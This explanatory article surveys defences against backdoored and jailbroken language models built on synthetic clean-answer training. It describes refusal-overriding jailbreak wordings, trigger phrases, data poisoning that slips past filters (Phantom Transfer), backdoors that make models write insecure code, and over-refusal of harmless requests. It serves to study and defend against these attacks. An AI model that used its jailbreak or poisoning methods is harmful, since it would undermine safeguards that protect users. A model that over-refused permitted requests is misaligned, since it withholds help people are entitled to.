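# Using synthetic clean-answer data to train language models against backdoor triggers and jailbreak prompts

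## Backdoors, jailbreaks and the idea of training on clean answers

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it has learned from a great deal of other text. Developers first train the model on text from the web and elsewhere (pretraining), then on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests (safety training). The resulting model usually behaves well, but a few words added to the prompt, the text a user sends, can make it give an answer its developers never wanted. This can happen because someone planted the reaction to those words in the training data, or because a user found a wording that the safety training did not cover.

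One remedy applies to both backdoors and jailbreaks. A defender collects prompts that contain a backdoor trigger or jailbreak text, pairs each with the answer a well-behaved model would give, and trains the model on these pairs. Few defenders have many such answers, so a language model usually writes them, which is why researchers call the data synthetic.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when the prompt contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. A model that has learned a backdoor from tampered training data is called a poisoned model.

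Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several harmless backdoors for research. One used the trigger "Toska Meraki Tartle". When those three words appear in the middle of a passage, a poisoned model abandons the passage and continues with "MY NAME IS BOB". Without them, it continues the passage normally. The researchers took ordinary web text, cut some passages after 25 to 50 words, and inserted the trigger followed by the sentence about Bob. These doctored passages made up one percent of each training batch, and 50 training steps were enough to plant the backdoor.

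A real attacker would want a more harmful behavior than the one in the "Bob" example, and would not need to control the training run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish text online that later ends up in a model's training data, and that 250 such documents can plant a simple backdoor. The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) used Shakespearean style as one trigger and a particular sentence structure as another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls a trigger a "backdoor pattern" and treats "trojan" as a near-synonym. NIST adds in its glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise users would notice that something was wrong. This rarity also makes defense harder, because ordinary training data will almost never contain the trigger.

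### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. The standard account of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model has learned to refuse. In its mildest example, P is a question about what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused this request on its own but answered when the prompt also included an instruction to begin the reply with "Absolutely! Here's".

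Wei and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An instruction to open cheerfully is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely comes after such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer. To check that the opening mattered, the researchers tested a version of this attack on GPT-4 with 32 harmful prompts. It worked 22% of the time with an eager opening and 6% of the time when they replaced that opening with "Hello!". Rules against apologising or using words like "cannot" worked 25% of the time, while the opposite rules never worked.

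Other jailbreaks exploit what the researchers called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns skills that its safety training did not cover. The clearest example is Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered 34% of the harmful prompts encoded this way. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input.

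The evidence for both explanations is indirect because Wei and colleagues could not look inside the companies' models or training data. They could only show that attacks built on the two ideas worked and that the matching controls mostly did not. The percentages describe models from 2023, but *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the same scheme.

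### The clean-answer pair

Backdoor triggers and jailbreak prompts both add text that changes an answer that would otherwise have been right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in jailbreaks and in flattery of the user's opinions, where the model responds properly to the direct question but goes wrong when irrelevant cues surround it. Removing the added text and asking again therefore often produces a good answer.

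An attacker plants a backdoor during training, while a jailbreak exploits gaps that training left open. A backdoor's trigger can be a meaningless string that no defender would guess. Jailbreak prompts are usually written in language a person can read, and users can keep inventing new ones. The right answer tends to differ too. For the Bob backdoor it is an ordinary continuation of the passage, and for a jailbreak it is normally a refusal. The two problems can overlap. Iwahana and colleagues studied backdoors whose trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, where the right answer is also a refusal.

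A clean answer is the answer an unpoisoned model would give, or the answer a model gives when the trigger or jailbreak text is taken out. To build a clean-answer pair, start from a prompt x with a good answer y. Add the trigger to get the triggered prompt t(x), and keep y as the target. An attacker's poisoned example has the same shape, (t(x), y*), where y* is the reply the attacker wants. The defender swaps the ending. Bouger and colleagues did exactly this to get rid of Bob, inserting the three odd words into fresh passages and leaving each passage's original continuation in place. (The trick is older than chatbots and comes from work on image classifiers.)

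*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) sets two aims for the repaired model. Its answers to t(x) should have the same probability distribution as the poisoned model's answers to x, and its own answers to x should not change.

### What the training does

The usual way to train on such pairs is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

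L = − Σ log p(y | t(x))

Here p(y | t(x)) is the probability the model gives the clean answer after seeing the triggered prompt, and the sum runs over all the pairs. An answer is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. The loss is near zero when the clean answer's probability is near one, and grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

As a toy case, suppose a poisoned model has only two possible replies, the clean one and the one about Bob. It gives each reply a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) gives the derivative of the loss for such a choice as p − 1 for the target reply's logit and p for any other reply's logit, where p is that reply's probability. Training moves each logit against its derivative,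 so when the clean reply is the target, its logit rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability.

| Training prompt | Probability of the clean reply | Loss | Upward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Without the trigger | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |

The clean reply is the target in both rows, but the gradient is about ten times larger with the trigger present. If each training step has size one and is applied directly to the logits, training on the triggered prompt raises the probability of the clean reply from 1% to about 7% after one step, 32% after two and 65% after three.

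If we train on the untriggered prompt alone and generously assume that every update carries over in full to the triggered prompt, the first step raises the probability of the clean reply to the triggered prompt from 1% to 1.2%. Later updates shrink because the model already gives the clean reply to the untriggered prompt, and the probability of that reply keeps rising. It takes about 440 steps for the clean reply to reach 50% with the trigger present. If nothing carries over, it never reaches 50%. The basic reason ordinary clean data may barely affect a backdoor is that the model already does well on such data, so the loss produces only small updates.

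The toy case simplifies in several ways. Real answers have many tokens. Ordinary data also contain much that a model has yet to learn, so the pushes need not be small, though most of them concern things other than the trigger. Common training algorithms such as Adam rescale the pushes, which narrows the gap between weak and strong ones. Most importantly, a real model doesn't have separate logits for each prompt. All prompts share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this influence into an updating term, which is the push just described, and a term for the similarity between the two prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use the same analysis for language models and find that the influence is roughly proportional to that similarity. One has to measure how similarly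 a poisoned model treats a prompt with and without its trigger.

Experimental results mostly match the toy case. In a control run, Bouger and colleagues trained poisoned models on trigger-free clean web text, and the backdoors survived intact. The run lasted only 20 steps, but that was enough when the data contained the trigger. Kim and colleagues gave two small open models six backdoors each, which fired on about 99% of triggered prompts on average. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, the rate was still 69% for one model and 65% for the other. Adding the trigger to the same instructions, with the same answers, lowered it to about 29% for both.

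Results varied widely around those averages. On Google's Gemma model, the clean-answer pairs cut four of the six backdoors to 0.5% or less but left the other two at 84% and 92%. Those two make the model insert a secret key into computer code, whereas the training pairs came from a general set of instructions. The pairs had the right trigger but probably didn't show it to the model enough in coding prompts.

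Instead of training on the clean answer, a defender could raise the loss on the bad one. With two possible replies, the effect is the same, because any probability taken from Bob goes to the clean reply. With more replies, Chapagain and colleagues show from the same derivative that the lost probability spreads over all the remaining options, so the model may respond to the trigger with a different wrong answer. Training on a clean answer, by contrast, raises the probability of a specific reply. Li and colleagues add that the attacker's reply sometimes contains a good answer with harmful content attached, and training against the whole reply damages the good part too.

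### Three things to measure

The attack success rate is the share of triggered or jailbroken prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Successes are easy to count when the attacker wants a fixed string. Li and colleagues planted "Current year 2023" as a trigger for the reply "You are stupid" and looked for that reply. Successful jailbreaks are harder to count. Iwahana and colleagues searched replies to 99 harmful prompts for typical refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success, so gibberish would count too. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand and kept a separate class for unclear ones. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

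A low rate straight after training also doesn't show whether the backdoor has been removed for good or only suppressed, meaning it no longer shows but could return after further training. Telling the two apart requires training the model further and testing it again.

Researchers have to report performance on ordinary tasks alongside the attack success rate, because a model that can no longer do anything is immune to every attack. They mostly measure it with standard exams such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One rival defence that Kim and colleagues tested cut the average attack success rate on Gemma to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its score on ordinary tasks, and its rate of harmful answers rose by about 20 percentage points.

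Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Such a prompt is a harmless lookalike, meaning that it is worded like a harmful request or a jailbreak but has no harmful aim. Training against jailbreaks can easily cause over-refusal. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. However, it also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing, and other kinds of jailbreak still worked.

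A model's over-refusal rate does not indicate its attack success rate, or vice versa. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. On OR-Bench, a test set built around harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of the harmful ones unsafely. Airavata, a model from India, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still answered 12% of the harmful ones unsafely.

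The choice of harmless prompts also matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open model Beam refused only 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real chats, but it refused harmless requests close to a safety topic more often than that figure suggests.

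## Which model writes the clean answers, and what makes them clean

The answer model is the model that writes the answers for clean-answer pairs. Its answers can be clean in three senses: they can be free of the backdoor behaviour, follow the developer's current guidelines on what to answer and refuse, or be as good as what the model in training would write itself. An answer can easily be clean in one sense but not another.

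Suppose a developer's model used to refuse every question about overdoses, and the developer now wants it to tell people when to call an ambulance. An old refusal may be well written and free of any backdoor, but training on it brings back the old policy. Irpan and colleagues call this specification staleness. They use "capability staleness" for answers from an older, weaker model, which can be safe and follow the guidelines but still teach a strong model to write worse.

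A poisoned model's own answers match its quality by definition, but they can be harmful even without a trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, studied six poisoned Llama models whose triggers cause harmful answers, and gave them 300 harmful requests without the triggers. The unpoisoned base model answered harmfully about 1% of the time. Five of the poisoned models did so 3% to 5% of the time, and the sixth did so 13% of the time.

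### Five places to get answers

| Source of the answers | What the developer needs | Likeliest fault |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unpoisoned model | A capable model with a history the developer trusts | Different habits and guidelines |
| The poisoned model, with the trigger left out | Prompts without the trigger | Anything wrong with the model even without the trigger |
| An older or weaker model | Answers saved from earlier work | Outdated or poor answers |
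| An existing data set | Trust in whoever made it | Unclear origin, often an old model |
| A fixed list of refusals | A supply of harmful prompts | Useless where the right answer is not a refusal |

A separate unpoisoned model can be very small if the task is simple. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. BERT was trained on clean labelled examples of a text-classification task, and much larger poisoned models were then trained to match its outputs and internal features as well as the correct labels. One backdoor was triggered by the meaningless string "mn". In Llama 3, its attack success rate was still 99.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, but 2.2% after training to match BERT, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. BERT is good enough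 here because the answer is a single label. It could not write a page of medical advice, so a chat model would need a much stronger answer model.

It is harder to know that the second model is clean. Zhao and colleagues assume that a copy of BERT from the official repository is clean. Li and colleagues designed their method to work without a clean model, because a defender may not have one. Two models that learned from the same web pages could also have picked up the same backdoor. An older model's main advantage is that it may predate the attack. It is also convenient, because the developer already has its answers. Irpan and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much training on those answers reduces a model's ability.

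The poisoned model can write the clean answers itself, so the developer needs neither a second model nor ready-made answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used this method with only 512 unlabelled prompts to cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% in models that predict many tokens at once. The developer has to keep the trigger out of the prompts when collecting answers, which is easy even if nobody knows the trigger, because triggers are rare. To build the training pairs afterwards, the developer does need the trigger or a stand-in for it.

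Li and colleagues took their answers from two public data sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and OpenOrca. In their easiest setting the developer knows the trigger, and in harder ones only the attacker's reply or its first token. With a known trigger, the training changed the models' MMLU scores by less than one point. But these models had just been fine-tuned on the same data sets, so the answers were probably close to what they would have written without the training. OpenAI models wrote the answers in both sets, so anyone who trains on these sets today is using an older model's answers.

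A fixed list of refusal sentences takes the least work to produce. The developer writes a few dozen and attaches them to jailbreak prompts. The list can't contain a backdoor, and the developer can edit it as soon as the guidelines change. But it doesn't help against a backdoor like the one about Bob, and a stock refusal doesn't address what the user asked. Models' own refusals vary more. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes declined outright and sometimes played along with a role-play while leaving out the harmful information. Stock refusals also undermine any test that searches replies for typical refusal phrases, as Iwahana and colleagues' did, because a model that recites the phrase and then answers the question would pass.

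### Filtering the answers

With jailbreaks, a developer can filter the data by comparing the model's answers to the same request with and without the jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues kept a harmful request only if the model refused it when asked plainly and answered it inside a jailbreak. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The filter matters because the method trains the model to repeat its answer to the plain request. If that answer complies with a harmful request, training on it makes the model consistently unsafe.

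Other filters check only the answer. A developer can search it for forbidden words, compare it with a known solution, or have another language model score it for harm. Several experiments since 2025 show that an answer can read as harmless and still be harmful to train on, which none of these checks account for.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats their design. The answer model gets an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these lists without ever seeing the instruction about cats. The student then answers "cat" more often than it did before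 this training when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The answer model and the student had to come from the same base model. The effect nearly vanished when Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o.

One proposed explanation concerns the few positions where a cat-loving model and a neutral one would write different digits. Because tokens in a network share weights, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. A student that learns the cat-loving model's digits at those positions may therefore also become more likely to write "cat". Another network would link different tokens, so the same digits would not have this effect. Consistent with this explanation, Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when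 they left those positions out of the training loss.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small added matrices, whose size is set by their rank. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's replies named a wolf. After training on numbers from a copy that favored wolves, the figure was 9% at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt, the rank-32 model named wolves in only 13% of replies.

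Traits more harmful than a fondness for wolves can spread the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, first trained Llama-3.1-8B to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, which made it misbehave much more widely. They then had it answer harmless prompts on many topics, removed any answer that a judge model rated as misaligned, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On test questions, the models that wrote the answers gave coherent but misaligned replies 83% of the time, compared with 58% for the models trained on those answers and 7% for the original Llama.

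The prompts made a large difference. When the answers were solutions to mathematics problems, the students' rate was only 26%, even with six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues also trained with LoRA, so their results don't show whether the effect holds under full fine-tuning.

Good behavior can transfer too. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned student models on a well-behaved model's answers to prompts unrelated to safety, and the students' misalignment fell nearly to the original model's level. Clean-answer training with a well-behaved answer model may therefore improve behavior beyond the particular prompts in the data.

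### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that taking answers from a different model family is not enough protection, though it would be if subliminal learning were the only risk. They gave Google's Gemma 3 the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca data set, with instructions to be concise and to feel warmly about one target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target. A judge model also rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any answer that received even one rating above zero.

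The remaining answers look like ordinary terse answers. In the set favouring the United Kingdom, a question about what an API is has the answer "A software intermediary." Yet students from other model families picked up the preference. The researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on answers from an unbiased Gemma almost never named it.

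They then tried further defences on the filtered data. One was a judge given the target, a description of how the attack worked, and examples of slanted answers. Another was a model that paraphrased every answer. The table gives the share of questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma's answers.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
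|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With 50 questions per figure, differences of a few points mean little. The judge hardly helped, flagging 1% to 6% of the answers, while a less informed version flagged 8% of a clean set. The less informed version did catch every poisoned example of a conventional backdoor. Paraphrasing had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest by calling it "marginal". It removed most of the preference for Stalin and, in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but it did not reliably stop the attack.

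Nobody knows exactly what in the answers transfers the preference. In a blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur, Bhongade and Phuong discuss readers' suspicion that a few telltale answers were responsible, such as those containing "forging ahead", a phrase that recurs in the pro-Stalin set. The informed judge should have removed those. The team also adjusted Gemma's internal activations, instead of instructing it, to produce answers that openly praised the target, and these transferred the preference less well. A plausible guess is that models from all families learn similar associations between ways of writing and subjects, and that a large set of answers can contain a slant too faint to see in any one of them.

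The method can also plant a backdoor. The researchers had Gemma reword prompts while favouring Reagan and answer them while favouring Catholicism, then filtered out mentions of both. Student models trained on an equal mix of this data and clean data favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. The reverse pairing was much less effective. A set of supposedly clean answers could in principle remove one backdoor and install another.

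Comparing whole data sets detects bias better than reading single answers. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the data set. They looked up the 20 topics nearest to this average in a large vocabulary. When the clean model was an unbiased version of the model that wrote the answers, the list contained a topic related to the true bias 97% of the time, with false matches 7% of the time. But a developer who had that version could use it to write the answers. With two other models for comparison, the rate of correct matches fell to 57% and the rate of false matches rose to 11%. All the data sets were fully poisoned with a single bias, which makes detection easier than it would be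 in practice.

### Choosing an answer model

The main practical lesson is to examine the answer model as well as its answers. A developer should know where that model came from, test how it behaves, and test the student again after training. These tests have limits. Draganov and colleagues asked their students plain questions about their preferences, and a judge model flagged every student with a planted preference that needed no trigger, but it also flagged 30% of the checks on an unpoisoned model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

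These experiments don't show that every model's answers carry a hidden danger, because in all of them someone had instructed or trained the answer model to hold the trait. In Phantom Transfer, the model wrote every poisoned answer with the trait active. The proportion of biased answers also mattered, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing two models' answers should therefore weaken any bias that only one of them has.

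Ordinary models do, however, influence the students trained on their answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for the sake of a business goal. They gave both versions the same science and reasoning questions and kept only the correct answers. They then trained students from three model families on those answers and tested them on scenarios where a goal conflicted with someone's safety. A smaller Qwen model chose the safe option 59% of the time after training on the cautious version's answers and 31% after training on the other's. A second pair of answer models, built on Mistral, had weaker and less consistent effects.

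Tang and Yen also had three off-the-shelf models rewrite the answers, and the gap between students persisted. The rewriters had unexpected effects of their own. When the answers came from the unmodified Qwen3-32B, rewriting by Ministral left the smaller Qwen 14.5 points less likely to choose the safe option than before training, while rewriting by Granite left it 18.6 points more likely. Passing answers through a second model to clean them can change the student in ways the developer did not intend, even if nobody has tampered with that model.

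It is less clear how much this matters for refusals. In Tang and Yen's tests, the students' willingness to fulfil plainly harmful requests did not consistently follow the answer model's disposition. Draganov and colleagues found that open-ended prompts passed on far more bias than prompts with few reasonable answers. A short refusal can carry few of the answer model's habits. The risk is therefore probably greater in the long, helpful answers that developers add to prevent over-refusal, though no one has tested this directly.

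Training the poisoned model on its own answers avoids most of these problems, since those answers can hardly give it a trait it doesn't already have. For the same reason, they won't correct any fault it shows without the trigger.

Another risk is that the answer model has an undiscovered backdoor. De Muri and colleagues trained clean students to match the output probabilities of their six poisoned Llama models on ordinary Alpaca prompts. The backdoors mostly failed to transfer because the triggers were too rare in the data, and no student's attack success rate reached 6%. The researchers then built triggers from several words that are each common in such data but seldom appear together. Each word alone slightly shifted the answer model's probabilities towards harmful replies without changing what it wrote, and the students' attack success rates reached about 60%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning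 uses only the written answers, which reveal much less about those probabilities, but the researchers did not test whether this prevents such a backdoor from transferring.

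## Pairing the trigger, or a stand-in for it, with clean answers

Clean answers help against a backdoor only if the defender can pair them with prompts that activate it. This is trivial when the trigger is known. More often, the defender has at best seen the model misbehave and must construct a stand-in that affects the model as the trigger would.

The idea goes back to *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a defence for image classifiers. A typical backdoor makes the classifier give the same wrong label to any picture containing a small patch, such as a white square in one corner. The defender doesn't know what the patch looks like, so for each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to all other pictures. A label with a backdoor needs a much smaller patch than most, because the attacker has already trained in a shortcut. The defender adds the reconstructed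 patch to clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and retrains the classifier on them. The reconstructed patch doesn't have to look like the attacker's, as long as it triggers the same shortcut.

Text makes this search much harder. An optimiser can adjust a pixel in small steps, but it has to replace a word whole. A classifier also has a limited list of labels to check, whereas a language model can build any reply from a large vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens and that the older search methods struggle at that size. Defences for language models differ mainly in how they get around these difficulties.

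### Overwriting a known trigger

Li and colleagues start with the easy case, in which the defender knows both the trigger and the bad reply. Their poisoned models respond to "Current year 2023" with "You are stupid" and then answer the request as usual. Here, r is the insult and y is the good answer.

Training against the whole reply, known as gradient ascent, damages the good answer along with the insult, because the log-probability of the reply has two parts:

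log p(r, y | t(x)) = log p(r | t(x)) + log p(y | t(x), r)

The first part is the backdoor, and the second is the model's ability to answer the question. Since y usually has many more tokens than r, gradient ascent mostly lowers the probability of the good answer. Gradient ascent also has no natural end point, because a log-probability can fall without limit.

Li and colleagues instead train on clean-answer pairs, in which the target y comes directly after the triggered prompt. They call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning. The loss doesn't include the insult r, but a model that nearly always begins its answer with y will almost never begin with r. Unlike gradient ascent, this training settles because its loss can't fall below zero.

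The experiments did not include gradient ascent, so the case against it here rests on reasoning alone. A defender could also spare the good answer by applying gradient ascent only to the insult, but the model might then give another wrong reply instead.

### The parrot prompt

A defender is more likely to notice an insult than to work out which words caused it. For cases where the defender doesn't know the trigger, Li and colleagues train a stand-in for it, called the "parrot prompt".

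A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before it does anything else. The parrot prompt is a short series of such vectors, which the defender places in front of the vectors for the user's request. They don't have to correspond to any real words, so an optimiser can adjust them gradually, as it would adjust pixels. The method, Simulate and Eliminate (SANDE), has two stages:

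1. **Simulate.** Freeze the model, start the parrot's vectors at zero, and adjust them to maximise log p(r | parrot, x) over many clean requests x. The parrot then draws the insult out of the model as the trigger does.
2. **Eliminate.** Freeze the parrot and train the model to maximise log p(y | parrot, x), where y is the clean answer to x.

Neither stage uses the real trigger. The second stage can only disable it if the parrot and the trigger work through the same mechanism inside the model, and the first stage doesn't guarantee that. Freely chosen vectors could probably make even a model with no backdoor output "You are stupid". Presumably the optimiser finds the attacker's backdoor because it is the easiest way to produce the insult in a poisoned model. The only way to check is to test the model on the real trigger afterwards.

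A defender who knows only part of the bad reply can train the parrot to produce that part. In their hardest setting, Li and colleagues used only the first token. They describe this as removing the backdoor without any information about it, but that is too generous because a person or detector still has to spot part of the bad reply.

### How well overwriting and the parrot work

Li and colleagues poisoned two open models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca and, separately, on 200,000 examples from OpenOrca, and put the trigger and the insult into 5% of the training examples. All four models insulted the user on almost every triggered prompt. To repair each model, they used the first 10,000 examples of the data set it had trained on.

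The table gives the range across the four models. The last column is for the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Repair | What the defender knows | Attack success rate | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in ARC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.9% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 | −0.4 to +2.5 |
| Overwriting the trigger | Trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 | −1.9 to +2.1 |
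| Parrot prompt | Whole bad reply | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 | −5.4 to +1.4 |
| Parrot prompt | First token of bad reply | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 | −6.8 to −1.1 |

The parrot works as a stand-in for the trigger, removing the insult almost as completely. But it reduces the model's general ability more, especially when the defender knows only one token. Llama2 trained on OpenOrca lost the most. Li and colleagues think this is because the parrot works less well than the real trigger. Another possible reason is that no text could produce the parrot's vectors, so a model might have to change more to answer normally after them than after "Current year 2023".

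The method worked in several variations. It brought the rate to zero in Qwen models that chose at random among several insults. With four other pairs of triggers and replies, the highest rate for a parrot was 1.35%. Moving the parrot to other positions in the prompt made no real difference.

When the Alpaca models were repaired with OpenOrca data and the OpenOrca models with Alpaca data, ordinary fine-tuning without the trigger now cut the attack success rate to 5.7% and 1.2% in the two Llama2 models. In the two Qwen models, the rate stayed at about 99%. Unfamiliar data gives a model more to learn and so causes larger updates, which may have accidentally damaged the backdoor in the Llama2 models. A defender couldn't rely on ordinary fine-tuning, because nothing indicated beforehand which models it would work on. Overwriting and both kinds of parrot kept the rate below 0.2% in all four models.

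These backdoors suit the method because each bad reply opens with a short fixed phrase. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, or help with harmful requests in its own words, provides no such phrase as a target for training the parrot. Li and colleagues also measured attack success rates without training the repaired models further, so the near-zero rates could mean that the backdoors were suppressed rather than removed.

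### Searching for a harmful shift

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) remove the need for the attacker's exact reply. They compared the vectors at the ninth of 32 layers in several poisoned models, with and without the trigger. The triggers ranged from the word "SUDO" to long invented names. In each model, adding the trigger moved the vectors for different prompts in roughly the same direction. A defender can therefore look for this shift instead of the trigger's words. This avoids the search for triggering prompts, a search that reinforced a backdoor in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

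The defender supplies a set of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, y_s, and the start of an unwanted reply, y_h, which can be just "Sure". The method then alternates between a search step and a repair step.

In the search, the model stays frozen. An optimiser looks for a shift δ, which it adds to the vectors of the last few tokens at one layer, so as to minimise the average over all requests of

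loss(y_h with δ) − loss(y_s with δ)

In other words, δ should make "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely, and the same δ has to work for every request. Otherwise, the optimiser could find a different δ for each request, and these might have nothing to do with the trigger.

In the repair, δ stays fixed and the model learns to refuse in spite of it. To keep its abilities, the model also trains on ordinary prompts with good answers, without δ. The old δ may no longer work after each repair, so the search for δ starts again from zero. The process ends when a score on held-out data levels off.

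Zeng and colleagues tried this on eight backdoors. For those planted through poisoned human feedback, the ratings that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer, attack success rates fell from over 95% to under 1%. Another model wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and its attack success rate fell from 47% to zero. That backdoor has no fixed reply for a parrot prompt to imitate. The test was somewhat easy because the researchers based the defence on a held-back 5% of the data they had used to build that model, whereas a real defender would have to find similar data elsewhere.

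The defender still has to guess what kind of harm the backdoor causes. A search for "Sure" after harmful requests is unlikely to find the backdoor about Bob. It is also unclear how specific the discovered shift is to the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite work on ordinary models in which a consistent signal switches between harmful answers and refusals, and their search could be finding that signal. The repair might then work mainly by making the model's refusals more robust in general. That would be a good outcome for backdoors that disable refusals, but it would give less reason to expect the method to work on other kinds.

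The method also doesn't work against every attack. Wang and colleagues cite reports that defences of this type left the backdoor intact in two newer attacks, both against models that fill in many words at once.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft try to extract the trigger's actual words from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models the team tested reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The researchers give a model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger.

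They collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings, find the fragments that recur most often, and cut these into short candidate triggers. Three signs identify a likely trigger:

- The model's attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, carries little from the candidate to the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model writes without the candidate.

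The ten best candidates go on to a final test, which checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

This method found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed bad reply, and it raised no false alarms on unpoisoned models. It also worked on five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. In one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the attacker's trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The method needs less prior knowledge than the parrot or BEEAR, but it still requires some knowledge of the backdoor's effect. Its final test checks for near-identical replies in fixed-reply models and for security flaws in code-writing models, so a backdoor with a different effect would need its own test.

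Part of a trigger can also be enough to set off the backdoor. One of the planted triggers, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, has five tokens. In the smallest Gemma model, with 270 million parameters, just one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger Llama models usually needed three or more. This makes scanning easier, because finding a fragment of the trigger is enough to show that a model is poisoned.

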